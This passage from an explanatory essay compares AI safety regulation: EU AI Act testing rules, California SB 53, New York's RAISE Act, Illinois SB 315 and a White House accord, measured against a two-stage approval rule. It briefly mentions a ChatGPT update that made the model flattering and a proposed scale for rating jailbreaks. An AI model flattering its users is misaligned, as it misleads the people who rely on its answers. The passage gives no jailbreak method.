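Amendments in 2026 delayed much of this system. Member states now have until August 2, 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year later than before. Articles 60 and 61 began to apply in August 2026, but the main duties for the listed high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027. The main duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys, start on August 2, 2028. Until those duties apply, a company has little reason to ask permission for a test, because it can launch the finished product without the assessment that the test would help it pass.

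### American laws and the White House Accord

American states have concentrated on the largest developers and the worst disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the company uses its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model.

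The company largely sets its own standard, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Each such fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires a published framework, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill closest to a safety review that could stop a launch.

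Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Approval before people are exposed | Published safety framework | Independent audit | Small product updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Yes, for tests of listed high-risk systems | No | No | Not usually, once the product is on the market |
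| California SB 53 | No | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Yearly, from 2028 | No |

A yearly audit may reveal that a company ignored its own framework, but unless the audit happens to come before a launch, people will already be using the product.

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These steps could improve companies' own reviews, but they don't let the government decide on each release, and they concern how a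 company is organised more than any particular update.

### How close these come to a two-stage rule

The EU comes closest to the first stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule, which caps the size of a trial. Its authorities can reject a test that involves too many people, although the AI Act sets only a maximum length for tests, not a maximum number of participants. The EU mostly lacks the second stage, in which a regulator decides on release. Companies usually certify their own products, and authorities can order a dangerous product off the market only after it has gone on sale.

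The state laws include neither stage. They require the developer to explain how it will decide, and penalize it if it doesn't do what it said. The White House Accord may add people inside and outside each company who can object, but the company still makes the decision.

Anthropic came closer to the rule voluntarily. It limited access, waited until it considered its safeguards adequate and then released the model widely. In October it went further and created three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply. The most dangerous abilities therefore remain restricted indefinitely, which a choice between full release and withdrawal doesn't allow for. But Anthropic, which earns money from a release, decided who got access first and when everyone else did.

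When the government briefly imposed the export controls after release, there were no agreed criteria for the decision. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The government might disagree, but with a shared scale, both sides could at least see what they disagreed about.

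Anthropic has also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The testers could assess both independently before release, though the promise doesn't include a veto.

None of these measures would have required outside approval for ChatGPT's flattering update or most of the changes that Meta reviews each month.
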